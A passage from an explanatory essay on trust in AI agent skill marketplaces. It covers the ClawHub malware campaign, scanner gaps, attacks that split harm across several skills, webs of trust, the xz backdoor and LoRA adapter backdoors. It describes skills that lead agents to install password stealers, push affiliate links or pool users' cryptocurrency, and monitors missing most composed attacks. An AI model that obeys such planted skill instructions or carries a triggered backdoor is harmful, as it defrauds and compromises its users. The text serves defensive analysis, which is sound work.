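Dana could learn from a signature who released pdf-forms, but someone still has to look at the files to find out whether the script steals passwords. A marketplace operator can check them once on behalf of all users. The operator is then a central authority with a bigger job than a certificate authority, because it vouches for what a component does as well as who published it.

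A shared review saves a lot of effort. If 1,000 users each paid for the $40 check in Dana's example, they would spend $40,000 on reading the same files. A marketplace could instead spend $1,000 on one much more careful review. But an attack that gets past that review can reach all 1,000 users.

Before listing a component, an operator can set entry requirements for publishers, run automated scanners and have people read the files. Entry requirements range from a GitHub account of a certain age to the legal identity checks that Google is introducing for Android developers. A badge can show users which checks a publisher or component has passed. Later, the operator can remove a listing, ban its publisher and, if users' software allows it, disable installed copies.

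Human review is the hardest of these to scale. OpenClaw, the project behind ClawHub, scans thousands of newly published skills and updates every day. If there were 2,000 a day and each took half an hour to read, the marketplace would need 125 people working eight-hour days. Marketplaces therefore rely mostly on scanners and on removing whatever the scanners missed. Fast removal greatly reduces the number of people a malicious skill reaches. A skill that gains 50 users a day reaches 50 people if the operator removes it after one day, and 9,000 if the operator removes it after six months.

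### What got past older stores

Phone-app stores have a fairly good record. Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge studied 12 million Android devices for *How Did That Get in My Phone?* (2021). Google's Play store accounted for 87% of all installations but only 67% of installations of unwanted apps, which include malware and apps with intrusive advertising. Alternative stores accounted for 5.7% of all installations and over 10% of the unwanted ones. An installation from an alternative store was therefore more than twice as likely to be unwanted as one from Play. Google's checks may explain much of this difference, although the stores also attract different apps and users.

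A strict review can still miss an attack that the publisher doesn't know about. Apple reviews every app before listing it, but in 2015 it let through a batch of infected apps, including a version of WeChat. Their developers had used a tampered copy of Apple's programming tools.

The most detailed measurements come from the Chrome Web Store, Google's marketplace for browser extensions. *Did I Vet You Before?* (Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador, 2024) uses data collected daily from the store between March 2020 and March 2024. The data cover 366,617 extensions and include the labels that Google gives to those it takes down. Google had labelled 5,647 of the extensions as malware, about 1.5%, and these had stayed in the store for a median of 282 days. Of the extensions that Google took down for any violation, 59% had been available for more than a year and only 4% for less than a week.

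The 59% makes the store look worse than it was. Many of the removed extensions just put wallpaper on the browser's new-tab page, and Google didn't ban large sets of near-identical extensions until June 2021, so some had presumably broken no rule when they were published. The malware label isn't fully reliable, because Google sometimes labeled extensions with almost identical code differently. The study also can't show what share of malicious submissions the review caught, since rejected extensions never appeared in the store.

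The same material often came back, which is harder to excuse. Moreno and colleagues grouped extensions by behaviour and found that 86% of the offending ones closely resembled something Google had already taken down. They also found 663 publishers who still had suspect extensions in the store after several removals.

Since version 117, Chrome has disabled installed extensions that Google labels as malware. This helps people who installed one before its removal, but only once Google has noticed the problem. *A Study on Malicious Browser Extensions in 2025* (2025) reports that malicious extensions built for the study got into both the Chrome and Firefox stores, including a to-do list with hidden code that inserted advertisements into web pages.

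Code-editor marketplaces resemble skill marketplaces more closely, because an extension can usually access whatever the developer's editor can. In 2024 Amit Assaraf and two colleagues copied Dracula, a popular colour theme for Microsoft's Visual Studio Code, and published it as Darcula. Their version also sent back details of the user's computer. They earned Microsoft's tick for verified publishers just by registering a matching web domain. But when Microsoft confirms that an extension is malicious, the editor uninstalls it automatically.

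### ClawHub's first malware campaign

ClawHub opened with almost none of these controls. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish, and there was virtually no security review. *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January 2026. On 31 January, seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from an account called hightower6eu.

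The skills were disguised as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube tools and other popular utilities. Some had 500 to 700 lines of professional-looking documentation, including a "prerequisites" section with instructions to install a helper program. The helper was malware that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The attack worked because users assumed that someone had checked any skill listed on the official marketplace.

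The security company Koi exposed the campaign on 1 February. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) describes how the researcher Oren Yomtov and his own OpenClaw agent audited every skill on the marketplace. Yomtov confirmed 341 as malicious, and 335 of those seemed to come from a single campaign. Later counts gave very different totals:

| Date in 2026 | Counted by | Malicious | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
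| 1 February | Koi | 341 | 2,857 listed skills | 11.9% |
| 5 February | Antiy | 1,184 | All packages in the upload history | Unknown |
| 16 February | Koi | 824 | Over 10,700 skills | About 8% |
| 1 June | OpenClaw | 206 | 67,453 listed skills | 0.3% |

Antiy's total is much higher than Koi's first count partly because it includes packages that ClawHub had already removed. Twelve accounts uploaded all 1,184 packages, and two of them uploaded 1,067, or 90%. A limit of ten uploads per account per day would have blocked 344 of the 354 skills that hightower6eu published on 31 January. The attacker could have opened more accounts, as the FakeGit attackers did on GitHub, but that would have taken more work.

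Removing the malicious skills took longer than finding the main culprits. ClawHub had removed most of them by 5 February, but 60 skills from another account were still available and had been downloaded 14,285 times in total.

### Did ClawHub's changes work?

ClawHub's first response was a report button. If three users reported a skill, the marketplace hid it automatically. This was quick to introduce, but it relied on victims to notice the attack. Because accounts were easy to create, an attacker could also have used three of them to hide an honest competitor's skill.

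Later in February, ClawHub began checking every skill with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google. ClawHub computes a hash of the skill's files and looks for an existing verdict. If it finds none, it uploads the files, and a language model reads SKILL.md and any scripts it refers to. ClawHub automatically approves skills the model considers benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scan daily. In its announcement, OpenClaw warned that a skill could still use ordinary language to make an agent do something harmful without matching any known virus.

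Unit 42's *OpenClaw’s Skill Marketplace and the Emerging AI Supply Chain Threat* covers February to May, when VirusTotal and ClawHub's own scanner, ClawScan, were the main defences. The researchers found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked:

- Two fake trading assistants installed password-stealing software, using the same prerequisite trick as the February campaign. ClawHub's audit had passed one and given no verdict on the other.
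- A skill called omnicogg had 22 megabytes of padding in one file, which took it over the size limit of many scanners.
- A financial adviser called money-radar told agents to recommend products through the publisher's affiliate links.
- A skill called letssendit made agents pool cryptocurrency in its publisher's wallet, so that the publisher could profit from launching a new token.

It's impossible to tell from five skills how often the scanners failed, because Unit 42 doesn't report how many skills it examined. But at least two of the failures should have been easy to avoid. More than 300 skills in the original campaign had used the prerequisite trick, so there were plenty of examples to base detection on. The security company JFrog had publicly identified omnicogg in March, yet users could still download it in mid-May. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit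 42 reported them.

On 1 June ClawHub announced that it now checks skills before publishing them. ClawScan weighs three scanners' results and the publisher's history to rate each skill as clean, suspicious or malicious. The scanners disagree as much on ClawHub as in other studies, so ClawHub needs some way to combine their results. Each skill also gets a Skill Card listing its publisher, capabilities and scan results, which ClawHub verifies instead of copying the publisher's description.

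Part of the fall from 11.9% to 0.3% in the table is probably real improvement, since ClawHub removed the original campaign and now blocks a good deal of known malware. But Koi confirmed its cases by hand, while the June figure comes from ClawHub's own filter, so it leaves out any attack the filter missed. Unit 42's study ended too early to test the new system.

The new ratings may also be hard for users to act on. ClawScan rated 25,504 skills, or 38%, as suspicious. Users who see warnings on more than a third of skills will probably start to ignore them.

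ClawHub also seems to have raised its entry requirement. A user's publishing guide on ClawHub quotes an error message for GitHub accounts less than 14 days old, so a patient attacker would have to wait a week longer than before.

Removal is the weakest part of the system. According to ClawHub's *Moderation and Account Safety*, the marketplace can hide a listing, revoke a publisher's access tokens and ban the account, but installed copies stay in place. New downloads may also continue if another service has kept a copy. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) found that the official download service for the Go programming language still supplied malicious packages after their repositories disappeared from GitHub.

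### Why are skills harder to review than code?

A computer follows code exactly, but a language model has to interpret a skill's prose, so the result can depend on the model and the task. Harmful prose may also contain nothing that a virus scanner recognises. In February VirusTotal (2026) examined a skill whose files contained no malicious program but told users to download a password-protected archive and run the malicious program inside.

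A reviewer of prose instructions also has to judge intentions. Many honest websites earn money from affiliate links, so a reviewer of money-radar would have to decide whether its instructions would mislead users or just earn the publisher a commission. A scanner can easily find the links, but it can't answer that question by matching patterns.

A component's behavior can change after a marketplace reviews it. Every time someone used money-radar, it downloaded its product list from the publisher's website, so the publisher could change the agent's advice without releasing a new version. ClawHub's daily scan would miss such a change. Marketplace checks similarly missed AIR Security's test skill, which Hoppe (2026) describes in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*.

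### Harmless alone, harmful together

Even a perfect review of each skill would not rule out harm from skills used together. Agents often use several skills for one task, and because the skills share the model's context, the output of one becomes input for the next. *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (Zhu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who exploit this by splitting a harmful change across several skills.

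In one example, an agent uses three skills to turn a company's earnings call into an investment memo. The company is about to run out of money. The first skill classifies the warnings about this as regulatory disclosures, the second gives that category very little weight, and the third leaves out anything with a low weight. Each step has a plausible justification, but the finished memo recommends buying or holding the shares and doesn't mention that the company may fail.

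Zhu and colleagues define such an attack by three conditions. Let S₁ to Sₘ be the altered skills, let h be a measure of harm between 0 and 1, and let τ be the level at which harm counts:

1. A scanner that examines each Sᵢ separately rates it as safe.
2. When the agent uses all of the altered skills on a realistic request, h is greater than τ.
3. If any one skill goes back to its original version, h falls far below τ.

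To build test cases, the researchers had language-model agents rewrite real skills from ClawHub. They kept 213 cases that worked, averaging 3.25 skills each, and ran them on OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex with eight different models. The attacks succeeded 89.4% of the time, with model averages ranging from 76.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1% for Qwen 3. In attacks that used three skills, restoring one skill to its original version reduced the success rate to 13–18%.

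Scanners passed almost as many of the altered skills (87–94%, depending on the scanner) as of the originals (91–97%). Scanners that examined all the skills in an attack together did little better, passing about 82–83% of the altered sets. Defences that monitored the agent while it worked missed 88.5% of the attacks on average.

The researchers kept only cases that had already worked, so the 89.4% is not the chance that an attempted attack would succeed. They also ran everything in sandboxes, and newer models may resist better. A real attacker would need to control at least two skills on the same agent, but a publisher can do this by offering a suite of skills that users install with a single approval.

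An attacker may not need to publish anything. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) describes attacks that combine existing, unmodified skills, each of which passes vetting on its own. The attacker searches for skills that can do something harmful together and gets the agent to use them in the same session. The publishers may all be honest, so checking their identities or records wouldn't help.

No marketplace can test every combination. ClawHub's 67,453 skills form about 2.3 billion pairs, and scanning one pair per second would take 72 years. Dana's agent could check its own skills more easily, because 20 installed skills form only 190 pairs, but it would still need a better scanner than those in the study. Zhu and colleagues tried one that summarises what each skill does, then constructs a scenario in which the combined effects cause harm. It reduced the share of attacks that escaped detection by more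 than 30 percentage points when the attack passed from one skill to the next, as in the investment memo, but helped less when the harmful parts came together only in the final output.

### What a badge promises

Most badges promise much less than a user might assume. Some concern only the publisher, while others report the result of a scan:

| Badge | What it tells the user | What it doesn't establish |
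|---|---|---|
| Verified publisher on GitHub Marketplace | GitHub can contact the organisation, which uses two-factor login and has a verified domain | Whether the app is safe |
| Verified publisher for Visual Studio Code | The publisher controls a web domain | Whether the extension is safe |
| "Pass" on ClawHub | The audit found no visible issue above low risk | Whether the skill has hidden problems or will change its behaviour later |
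| "Pass" from an auditor on skills.sh | That auditor's check did not fail the skill | Whether the auditor missed something |

According to GitHub's *Applying for publisher verification for your organization*, the first of these applies to apps in GitHub's own marketplace, where it also allows the organisation to sell paid plans. It doesn't cover skills, so if paperclerk had a verified app there, that would not mean GitHub had checked the repository from which Dana installs pdf-forms.

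ClawHub tells users that a Pass "does not replace your own judgment". The warning is honest but doesn't help Dana much. The TrojanPony skill received three passes on skills.sh, but these would be stronger evidence of safety than one pass only if the auditors looked for different things.

OpenAI's approach is closer to a phone-app store's. When it opened ChatGPT's app directory to outside developers in December 2025, it required them to verify their identity and reviewed each app before listing it. But most of these apps are remote MCP servers, so their code can change after the review.

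Anthropic's protection depends on the customer's plan. Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) reports that the company opened its marketplace of skills and plugins to Team plans in February 2026. In August it began scanning these add-ons for malicious code, but only for customers on Enterprise plans, which require at least 20 seats. If Dana worked at a bookkeeping firm with ten employees, the firm would have to pay for twice as many seats as it uses to get the scan. Without the scan, Dana would have only Anthropic's usual advice to read the code.

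## Can developers and users vouch for one another?

If no company checks pdf-forms for Dana, people who know paperclerk might be able to vouch for it. A system in which users vouch for one another is called a web of trust. The best-known one comes from PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a program Phil Zimmermann released in 1991 for encrypting and signing messages. GnuPG, a free program that uses PGP's format, works the same way.

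PGP users vouch for one another's keys instead of relying on a certificate authority. When Ben has checked that a key is Chloe's, he signs it with his own. Anyone who thinks Ben is careful can then accept Chloe's key without meeting her.

### Whose key is it, and whose word counts?

GnuPG's *Validating other keys on your public keyring* distinguishes a key's validity from trust in its owner. A key is valid if it belongs to the person named on it. Trust in the owner is a judgment about how carefully that person checks other people's keys before signing them. Dana may be certain that a key is her brother's but also know that he signs any key people send him. GnuPG calculates validity from signatures, but Dana has to set her trust in each owner by hand, as unknown, none, marginal or full.

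By default, GnuPG accepts a key as valid if it meets two conditions:

1. Dana has signed the key herself, or one person she fully trusts has signed it, or three people she marginally trusts have. The signers' own keys must also be valid.
2. The chain of signatures from that key back to Dana's has no more than five steps.

Suppose Dana has met Ben, Chloe, Emil and Farah and signed their keys. She trusts Farah fully and the other three marginally. Whether GnuPG accepts paperclerk's key then depends on who has signed it:

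| Signers of paperclerk's key | Valid for Dana? |
|---|---|
| Ben and Chloe | No, one signer short |
| Ben, Chloe and Emil | Yes |
| Farah alone | Yes |
| A hundred people Dana has never rated | No |

If paperclerk now signs a friend's key, that signature doesn't count, because Dana has no opinion of how carefully paperclerk checks keys. If she sets paperclerk to full trust, the friend's key, three steps from her own, becomes valid too. A chain of five steps relies on four people besides Dana. If each of them independently has a 5% chance of signing a wrong key, the chain is sound about 81% of the time.

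Three marginal signers are good protection if they make their mistakes independently. If each has a 10% chance of being fooled, there is a one in a thousand chance that all three are fooled. But if all three copied the key from the same forged web page, the chance is closer to one in ten. The three keys might also belong to one person, as the OpenPGP developer Daniel Kahn Gillmor pointed out in a mailing-list exchange quoted in *How to find and verify a trust path?* (Jägenstedt, 2013). GnuPG's rule protects against this only if Dana gives trust to people and not just to keys she has come across.

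All this work tells Dana that the key is paperclerk's. It says nothing about whether paperclerk writes safe skills.

### Too few signatures, then too many

Most people never got as far as signing keys. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Whitten and Tygar gave 12 people 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted email with PGP 5.0. Only four managed it, and three accidentally sent the secret message unencrypted. In *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt* (2015), Ruoti and colleagues tested a newer PGP tool with ten pairs of people, and one pair succeeded. Participants in these studies didn't have to judge how carefully a stranger signs keys, which is harder.

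A web of trust is of little use unless most of its members are connected. Nearly 20 years after GnuPG appeared, people had published fewer than 4 million keys, and only about 50,000 of those belonged to the "strong set", in which a chain of signatures links every key to every other.

The system for sharing signatures also had a serious flaw. Volunteers ran keyservers that accepted signatures on any key from anyone, copied them to one another and never deleted them. In June 2019 someone used this to attach about 55,000 junk signatures to Gillmor's key, and more than twice as many to that of Robert J. Hansen, who maintains GnuPG's FAQ. GnuPG ignored the junk when deciding which keys were valid, but it still had to read all of it. Gillmor's *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding* (2019) reports that checking a single signature made with his flooded key took 145 seconds of processor time, instead of the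 usual much less than one. Hansen warned that importing either key would probably break a user's installation in ways that were hard to trace.

Developers had known about the weakness for years. anarc.at's *OpenPGP flooding attack mitigations* (2019) advised people to stop using keyservers. A newly launched replacement server left out all third-party signatures, and GnuPG soon began ignoring such signatures from keyservers by default. These changes fixed the flooding but also removed the signatures that made up the web of trust. Anyone who still wanted to rely on it had to get signatures from key owners or from a maintained list.

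### Why PyPI dropped PGP

PyPI, the Python registry, let developers upload PGP signatures with their packages for years. *Removing PGP from PyPI* (Stufft, 2023) explains why it stopped. Over three years, 1,069 keys had produced about 50,000 signatures. About 30% of the keys were missing from the major public keyservers, and nearly half of the rest had expired or weren't properly linked to an identity. That left 36% of the keys that could be meaningfully verified. This test was lenient, since it didn't require a chain of signatures connecting the key to someone the user knew.

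All the signatures together covered only 0.3% of the files uploaded in that period. The share had been 4% in 2016, according to a comment in the forum thread *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI*.

One user in the same thread objected that the low total was irrelevant, because some people had checked a few signers' keys themselves and verified every release from those signers, and PyPI had removed their means of doing so. The complaint is fair, since the signatures did work for those users. But they relied on keys they had personally checked and stored, which is closer to the key pinning described earlier than to a web of trust.

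The Python project later proposed that it also stop signing its own releases with PGP and rely on Sigstore. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, points out that Sigstore replaces the web of trust with centralised authorities. The proposal acknowledges that PGP and Sigstore have different security models, and that anyone still checking PGP signatures would have to switch to Sigstore or stop checking signatures.

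### Where the web of trust survived

In December 2025 Peter Gutmann, whose work on SSH keys came up earlier, asked on a security mailing list whether anything actually used the "cobweb of trust". One reply suggested Debian, a version of Linux built by volunteers, and Funk (2025) added the Linux kernel as another example.

To join Debian as a developer, an applicant needs a key that at least two existing members have signed, according to Debian's description of its keyring. Debian tells members not to sign anyone's key until they have met in person and checked the person's identity, for example by looking at a passport. However, several members can endorse a key instead of signing it, and Debian accepts pseudonyms in certain circumstances.

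Debian has advantages that the wider public using PGP lacked. It has only about a thousand developers, and many of them meet at conferences. They also have a reason to get their keys signed, because they can't upload packages otherwise. The project maintains the list of accepted keys and can remove keys from it.

Debian's users don't have to do any of this, because their computers check one signature from the project, much as they would with a company's software. Debian uses the web of trust to decide who may contribute, then acts as a central authority for everyone else. A group of skill developers could do the same, and Dana would only need to decide whether to trust the group.

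### A network that ignores false accounts

GnuPG resists false identities by requiring Dana to rate every signer, which is impractical in a network of thousands. A trust metric instead uses the whole pattern of vouching to calculate whom to accept. In *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification*, Levien and Aiken (1998) proposed a metric based on network flow. Levien later used a version of it to run Advogato, a website for free-software developers that opened in November 1999. Members certified one another, and the metric determined who could post articles.

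The simplest trust metric accepts everyone connected to a trusted starting member, called the seed, by a chain of certifications. Levien (2004), in *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics*, shows that one mistaken certification defeats it, because the first false account accepted can certify any number of others.

Levien's flow metric works more like a water supply. The seed starts with a fixed amount, and each account that receives any water uses one unit to be accepted and passes on the rest to the accounts it certifies. Each account also has a capacity, the most it can receive, which shrinks with distance from the seed. In this small example, account 6 belongs to an honest member whom an attacker has fooled into certifying account 7:

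| Account | Certifies | Steps from seed | Capacity | Can pass on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (seed) | 2 and 3 | 0 | 9 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 and 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 and 5 | Nobody | 2 | 2 each | 1 each |
| 6 (fooled) | 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 (attacker) | 8 to 1007 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 to 1007 (attacker) | One another | 4 or more | 1 each | 0 |

Account 3 receives three units, keeps one and passes two to account 6. Account 6 keeps one and passes the other to account 7, which keeps it. The metric accepts accounts 1 to 7 and none of the other thousand. Creating a million more false accounts would not help the attacker. The simplest metric would have accepted all 1,001 of the attacker's accounts.

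In general, if C is the set of fooled members and cₓ is the capacity of member x, then

number of false accounts accepted ≤ Σ (cₓ − 1), summed over every x in C.

Fooling account 6 therefore gains the attacker at most one account, and fooling account 3 would gain at most two. The attacker's influence depends on links from honest members and on how close those members are to the seed. On Advogato itself, the seed had a capacity of 800 and members one or two steps away had 200 each, so a mistake by one of those members could let in up to 199 false accounts.

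Ruderman (2004), in *A comparison of two trust metrics*, found a way around this limit. Suppose an attacker fools one well-placed member with a capacity of 400 and 400 distant members with a capacity of 1 each. By the formula, the attacker should get at most 399 false accounts. But if the well-placed member certifies a false account, which then certifies the 400 distant members, those members move closer to the seed. Their capacities rise to 25 each, which raises the limit to 9,999. The attacker would get that many only if enough flow reached those members from the rest of the network, so the real gain could be much smaller. A reader of Ruderman's blog post *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant* objected that the result depends on how one interprets the attack model.

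Ruderman preferred PageRank, Google's formula for ranking web pages. It models a surfer who starts at a trusted page, clicks links at random and stops at each page with probability p. The false pages' total score can't exceed (1/p − 1) times the score that the real pages that mistakenly link to them had before the attack. With the usual p of 0.15, the limit is about 5.7 times that score, however many false pages there are.

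Both methods need a trusted starting point. Without one, an attacker could copy the honest network using false accounts, and no formula could distinguish the copy from the original. Someone therefore has to choose the starting point, which introduces a small amount of the central authority that Douceur considered necessary.

Levien reported that Advogato had more than 1,000 active members and very little spam or trolling, and called this anecdotal evidence for the metric. But members didn't always certify people for the reasons the metric assumed. A fake account called "rms" claimed to be Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, and 288 members certified it at the highest level, making it the fourth most certified account at that level. One of them was fairly sure it wasn't Stallman but certified it anyway as a tribute. In a later book chapter, *Attack-Resistant Trust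 Metrics*, Levien concluded that the metrics had met their goals but that their assumptions have to match how people use the site.

### xz and the patient contributor

An attacker can also earn an honest link. Lasse Collin had maintained xz, a compression library used throughout Linux, as an unpaid hobby for more than a decade. Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins the story of the attack with a small, harmless patch that someone using the name Jia Tan sent to the project on 29 October 2021. More useful patches followed.

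In April 2022 a "Jigar Kumar" began complaining to the project's mailing list about how slowly Collin accepted these patches. On 8 June Collin wrote that "my ability to care has been fairly limited", mostly because of long-term mental health issues, and that xz was an unpaid hobby project. Later that month a "Dennis Ens" expressed sympathy but suggested that Collin hand over part of the project. Kumar's and Ens's email addresses don't seem to appear anywhere else on the internet, so both identities were probably false. By the end of June, Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

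Jia Tan could change the code directly by the end of 2022 and took over most of the maintenance in 2023. In February 2024, Jia Tan hid a backdoor among the library's test files and released a new version. A modified build script, included in the release package but not in the public repository, activated it. On affected systems, including Debian and Fedora, the backdoor would have let anyone with a certain private key run commands over SSH without logging in.

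Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, noticed that SSH logins were using too much processor time and traced the problem to a backdoor in xz. He reported it on 28 March 2024, when the new version had reached only test editions of Linux. As far as researchers know, nobody used the backdoor. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* reports that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used the library, so the damage could have been enormous.

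Checking Jia Tan's record more closely might not have helped, because nearly all of it was real. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) analysed the project's history and found that only eight of Jia Tan's commits were malicious. Most of the rest was documentation and translation, which builds a reputation without attracting much scrutiny. Some of Jia Tan's behaviour, such as putting in so much time, looks suspicious in hindsight, but enthusiastic newcomers do the same. Przymus and Durieux expect language models to make this kind of record easier to build. Jia Tan's took someone more than two years of work, starting in 2021, and a long record was reassuring largely because it took that much effort.

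A flow metric would have given Kumar and Ens no weight, since no honest member had vouched for them. But they didn't need weight to pressure Collin, who could make Jia Tan a maintainer on his own.

The attack led Jim Zemlin, head of the Linux Foundation, to ask in October 2024 for a better way for developers to vouch for one another (LF Decentralized Trust, *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF*). Developers would prove that they are real people with real relationships to other developers, without a central identity database. Reed, Gore and Montgomery presented a version for the Linux kernel at a conference in October 2026 (*Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood*, 2026).

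Such a system would have made it harder to invent Kumar and Ens. It might also have deterred someone who was unwilling to meet other developers. It would not stop a real person who intends to betray the project, and an intelligence service could find such a person. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that participants at a government security meeting considered it important to know who had helped develop their software. Knowing who Jia Tan was would have helped with an arrest, but it might not have revealed the plan.

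*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes that several people review each module, so that no single maintainer can approve a release. This addresses what went wrong with xz, provided the reviewers examine the package that users receive and not just the repository. But it is difficult to find several reviewers for each module, and for years xz barely had enough volunteers to fill the role of one maintainer.

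### A star is an unsigned vouch

Agent marketplaces have no web of trust, but they display plenty of informal vouching through GitHub stars, downloads and places in popular collections. These suggest that somebody approved of a skill, but they don't show what anyone checked, and a download may be automated.

In terms of Levien's model, a star count has no seed and no capacities. Each account can add a star, so an attacker's influence grows with the number of false accounts. Install counts can be even weaker evidence, as Orca Security found in one skill marketplace that accepted installation reports without checking who sent them. An outsider could inflate a skill's count there without creating any accounts. According to the summary in AppSec Adventures' *Skill Issues* (2026), that marketplace scanned skills when they were created and again only once they became popular, so a publisher could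 change a little-known skill in between without triggering a scan.

Collections add a different problem, because a collection's stars apply to every skill in it, including skills that the people who starred it have never seen. AIR Security demonstrated this in June 2026 with the test skill mentioned earlier, brand-landingpage, which offered to build web pages with Google's design tool Stitch. The Hacker News reports that AIR asked the maintainers of a collection with about 36,000 stars and 156 skills to include it, and they did within a few days. AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

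The skill directed agents to install Stitch software by following instructions on a website that looked like Google's but belonged to AIR. At first the link led to the genuine Stitch documentation. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that had instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address, which is how the company counted about 26,000 agents.

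Every scanner that AIR tried had passed the skill. One audit on skills.sh, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), rated a skill of that name safe in April and described AIR's website as the vendor's own. Tessl's *brand-landingpage*, a listing on another registry for what is probably the same skill, shows a passed security scan and a quality score of 94%.

Only the maintainers who accepted this skill had approved it. They were like a fooled member right next to the seed, except that nothing limited how much trust they could pass on. The 36,000 people who starred the collection had not vouched for this skill, and many presumably starred the collection before the skill existed.

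AIR used the collection and the advertisement together and had no comparison group, so we don't know how many installations the stars produced. Many of the people who saw the advertisement may never have looked at the star count. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* adds that the 26,000 figure comes from AIR alone, which has a commercial interest in the result. Even if that figure is wrong, a stranger got a skill into a respected collection in a few days, while Jia Tan needed more than a year to become a maintainer of xz.

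### Sharing audits instead of stars

Rust programmers have two tools that make vouching more specific. With cargo-crev, a reviewer signs a statement about the exact version of a package they read, including how thorough the review was and how well they understood the code. Reviewers also sign statements about how much they trust one another, and the software follows those links outwards from the user. This forms a web of trust about code and reviewers, whereas PGP's is about who owns which key.

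Mozilla's cargo-vet, released in 2022, is simpler. An organisation keeps a list of the package versions its staff have audited and the standard each one met, such as safe to run on a developer's computer or safe to use in a public product. Other organisations can import that list. If Mozilla has audited version 1.0 of a package, someone else needs to audit only the changes in version 1.1. The tool warns developers about any dependency that no accepted audit covers.

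Imports in cargo-vet aren't transitive. If a company imports Google's audits, it doesn't automatically accept the audits that Google imports from others. The designers chose this to keep trust relationships direct and easy to understand. It rules out the long chains that made PGP's web of trust ambitious, but I think that's the right choice and loses very little, since few users could ever judge the people in the middle of such a chain.

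Neither tool covers agent skills, but the same kind of record would work for them. An auditor could publish the hash of pdf-forms, the date and a statement such as "the script makes no network connections and the instructions refer to no outside pages". Dana's employer could then accept audits from two or three firms it knows. An auditor who followed that standard would have rejected AIR's skill because of its outside link. The main obstacle is labour. Companies share audits of Rust packages because they build products on those packages, but few have as much reason to read a hobbyist's form-filling skill.

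Some open-source projects now keep lists of contributors they vouch for. Mitchell Hashimoto, a software developer, released a tool for this called Vouch in early 2026, largely in response to a flood of careless AI-generated contributions. A project using Vouch can also list people it denounces, automatically turn away anyone it hasn't vouched for, and draw on other projects' lists. This is an easy way to filter out strangers who put in no effort. It offers little protection against someone like Jia Tan, whom Collin would gladly have vouched for, and a shared list would have carried that approval to other projects.

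ERC-8004, a standard proposed for the Ethereum blockchain in August 2025, applies the idea to agents themselves. It defines three public registries. One gives each agent an identity, another records feedback from its clients, and the third records the results of independent checks. Nobody can delete bad feedback unnoticed, and any marketplace can read the same history.

A permanent record doesn't make feedback reliable, and anyone can create blockchain addresses for free. According to the specification, false identities can inflate an agent's reputation. The summary function therefore requires the user to specify which clients' feedback to count. Those clients serve as the seed, and the user must choose them or rely on a company that offers to do so.

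The standard also covers agents and the services they offer but not the skills they load, so a well-rated agent could still install a malicious pdf-forms skill. Each identity is a token that its owner can sell, so a buyer can acquire an agent's good reputation, much as the buyer of Barcode Scanner stood to acquire its ten million users.

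## Does origin work for fine-tuned models and adapters?

Auditors can vouch for pdf-forms because they can read its instructions and its script. An adapter gives them nothing to read except numbers.

Suppose paperclerk also publishes an adapter that teaches a small model on Dana's laptop to sort incoming invoices into "routine" and "needs checking". A backdoor, meaning harmful behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears, could make the model call any invoice routine if it contained a certain phrase. Dana could test the adapter on a hundred old invoices and see them all sorted correctly, because none of them would contain the phrase. If she used the same adapter in her agent, it would also affect more of the agent's behaviour than a skill does, because a skill has an effect only when the model selects it, and the adapter changes the model itself.

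### What is in an adapter?

A language model consists mostly of large tables of numbers called weight matrices. Retraining all of them for every task is expensive, so LoRA leaves each original matrix W unchanged and trains only a correction to it, BA, the product of two smaller matrices, B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many as W.

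For an input x, the corrected matrix gives

(W + BA)x = Wx + B(Ax).

A boils the input down to 16 numbers, and B turns those 16 numbers into a change in the output.

Adapters are small enough to try on a whim. An adapter for Meta's Llama-2-7B is about 10 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the full model, according to *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024). *LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a search for "LoRA" on Hugging Face returned more than 36,000 results in May 2025. It argues that people who would never download a whole model from a stranger, when Meta's is available, will happily try a stranger's adapter.

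A reviewer can search a script for the line that sends out passwords, but an adapter has no such line, because each number has an effect only in combination with the others and with the billions in the base model. Two adapters can also behave identically without sharing any numbers, because for any invertible 16 × 16 matrix M, the pair BM and M⁻¹A has the same product as B and A. Dana can only test the model's behaviour, run statistical scans of the weights, and consider what she knows about the publisher. She therefore has to rely on origin more than she would for code.

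### Harmful code in a model file

A model file can also run malicious code on Dana's computer, and that problem has a much better solution. For years, developers commonly saved models in pickle, Python's general format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call functions that run commands. Someone who opens a malicious pickle file therefore runs the attacker's code before using the model. In February 2024, JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. A year later, ReversingLabs found two more in damaged pickle files that the site's scanner had failed to flag.

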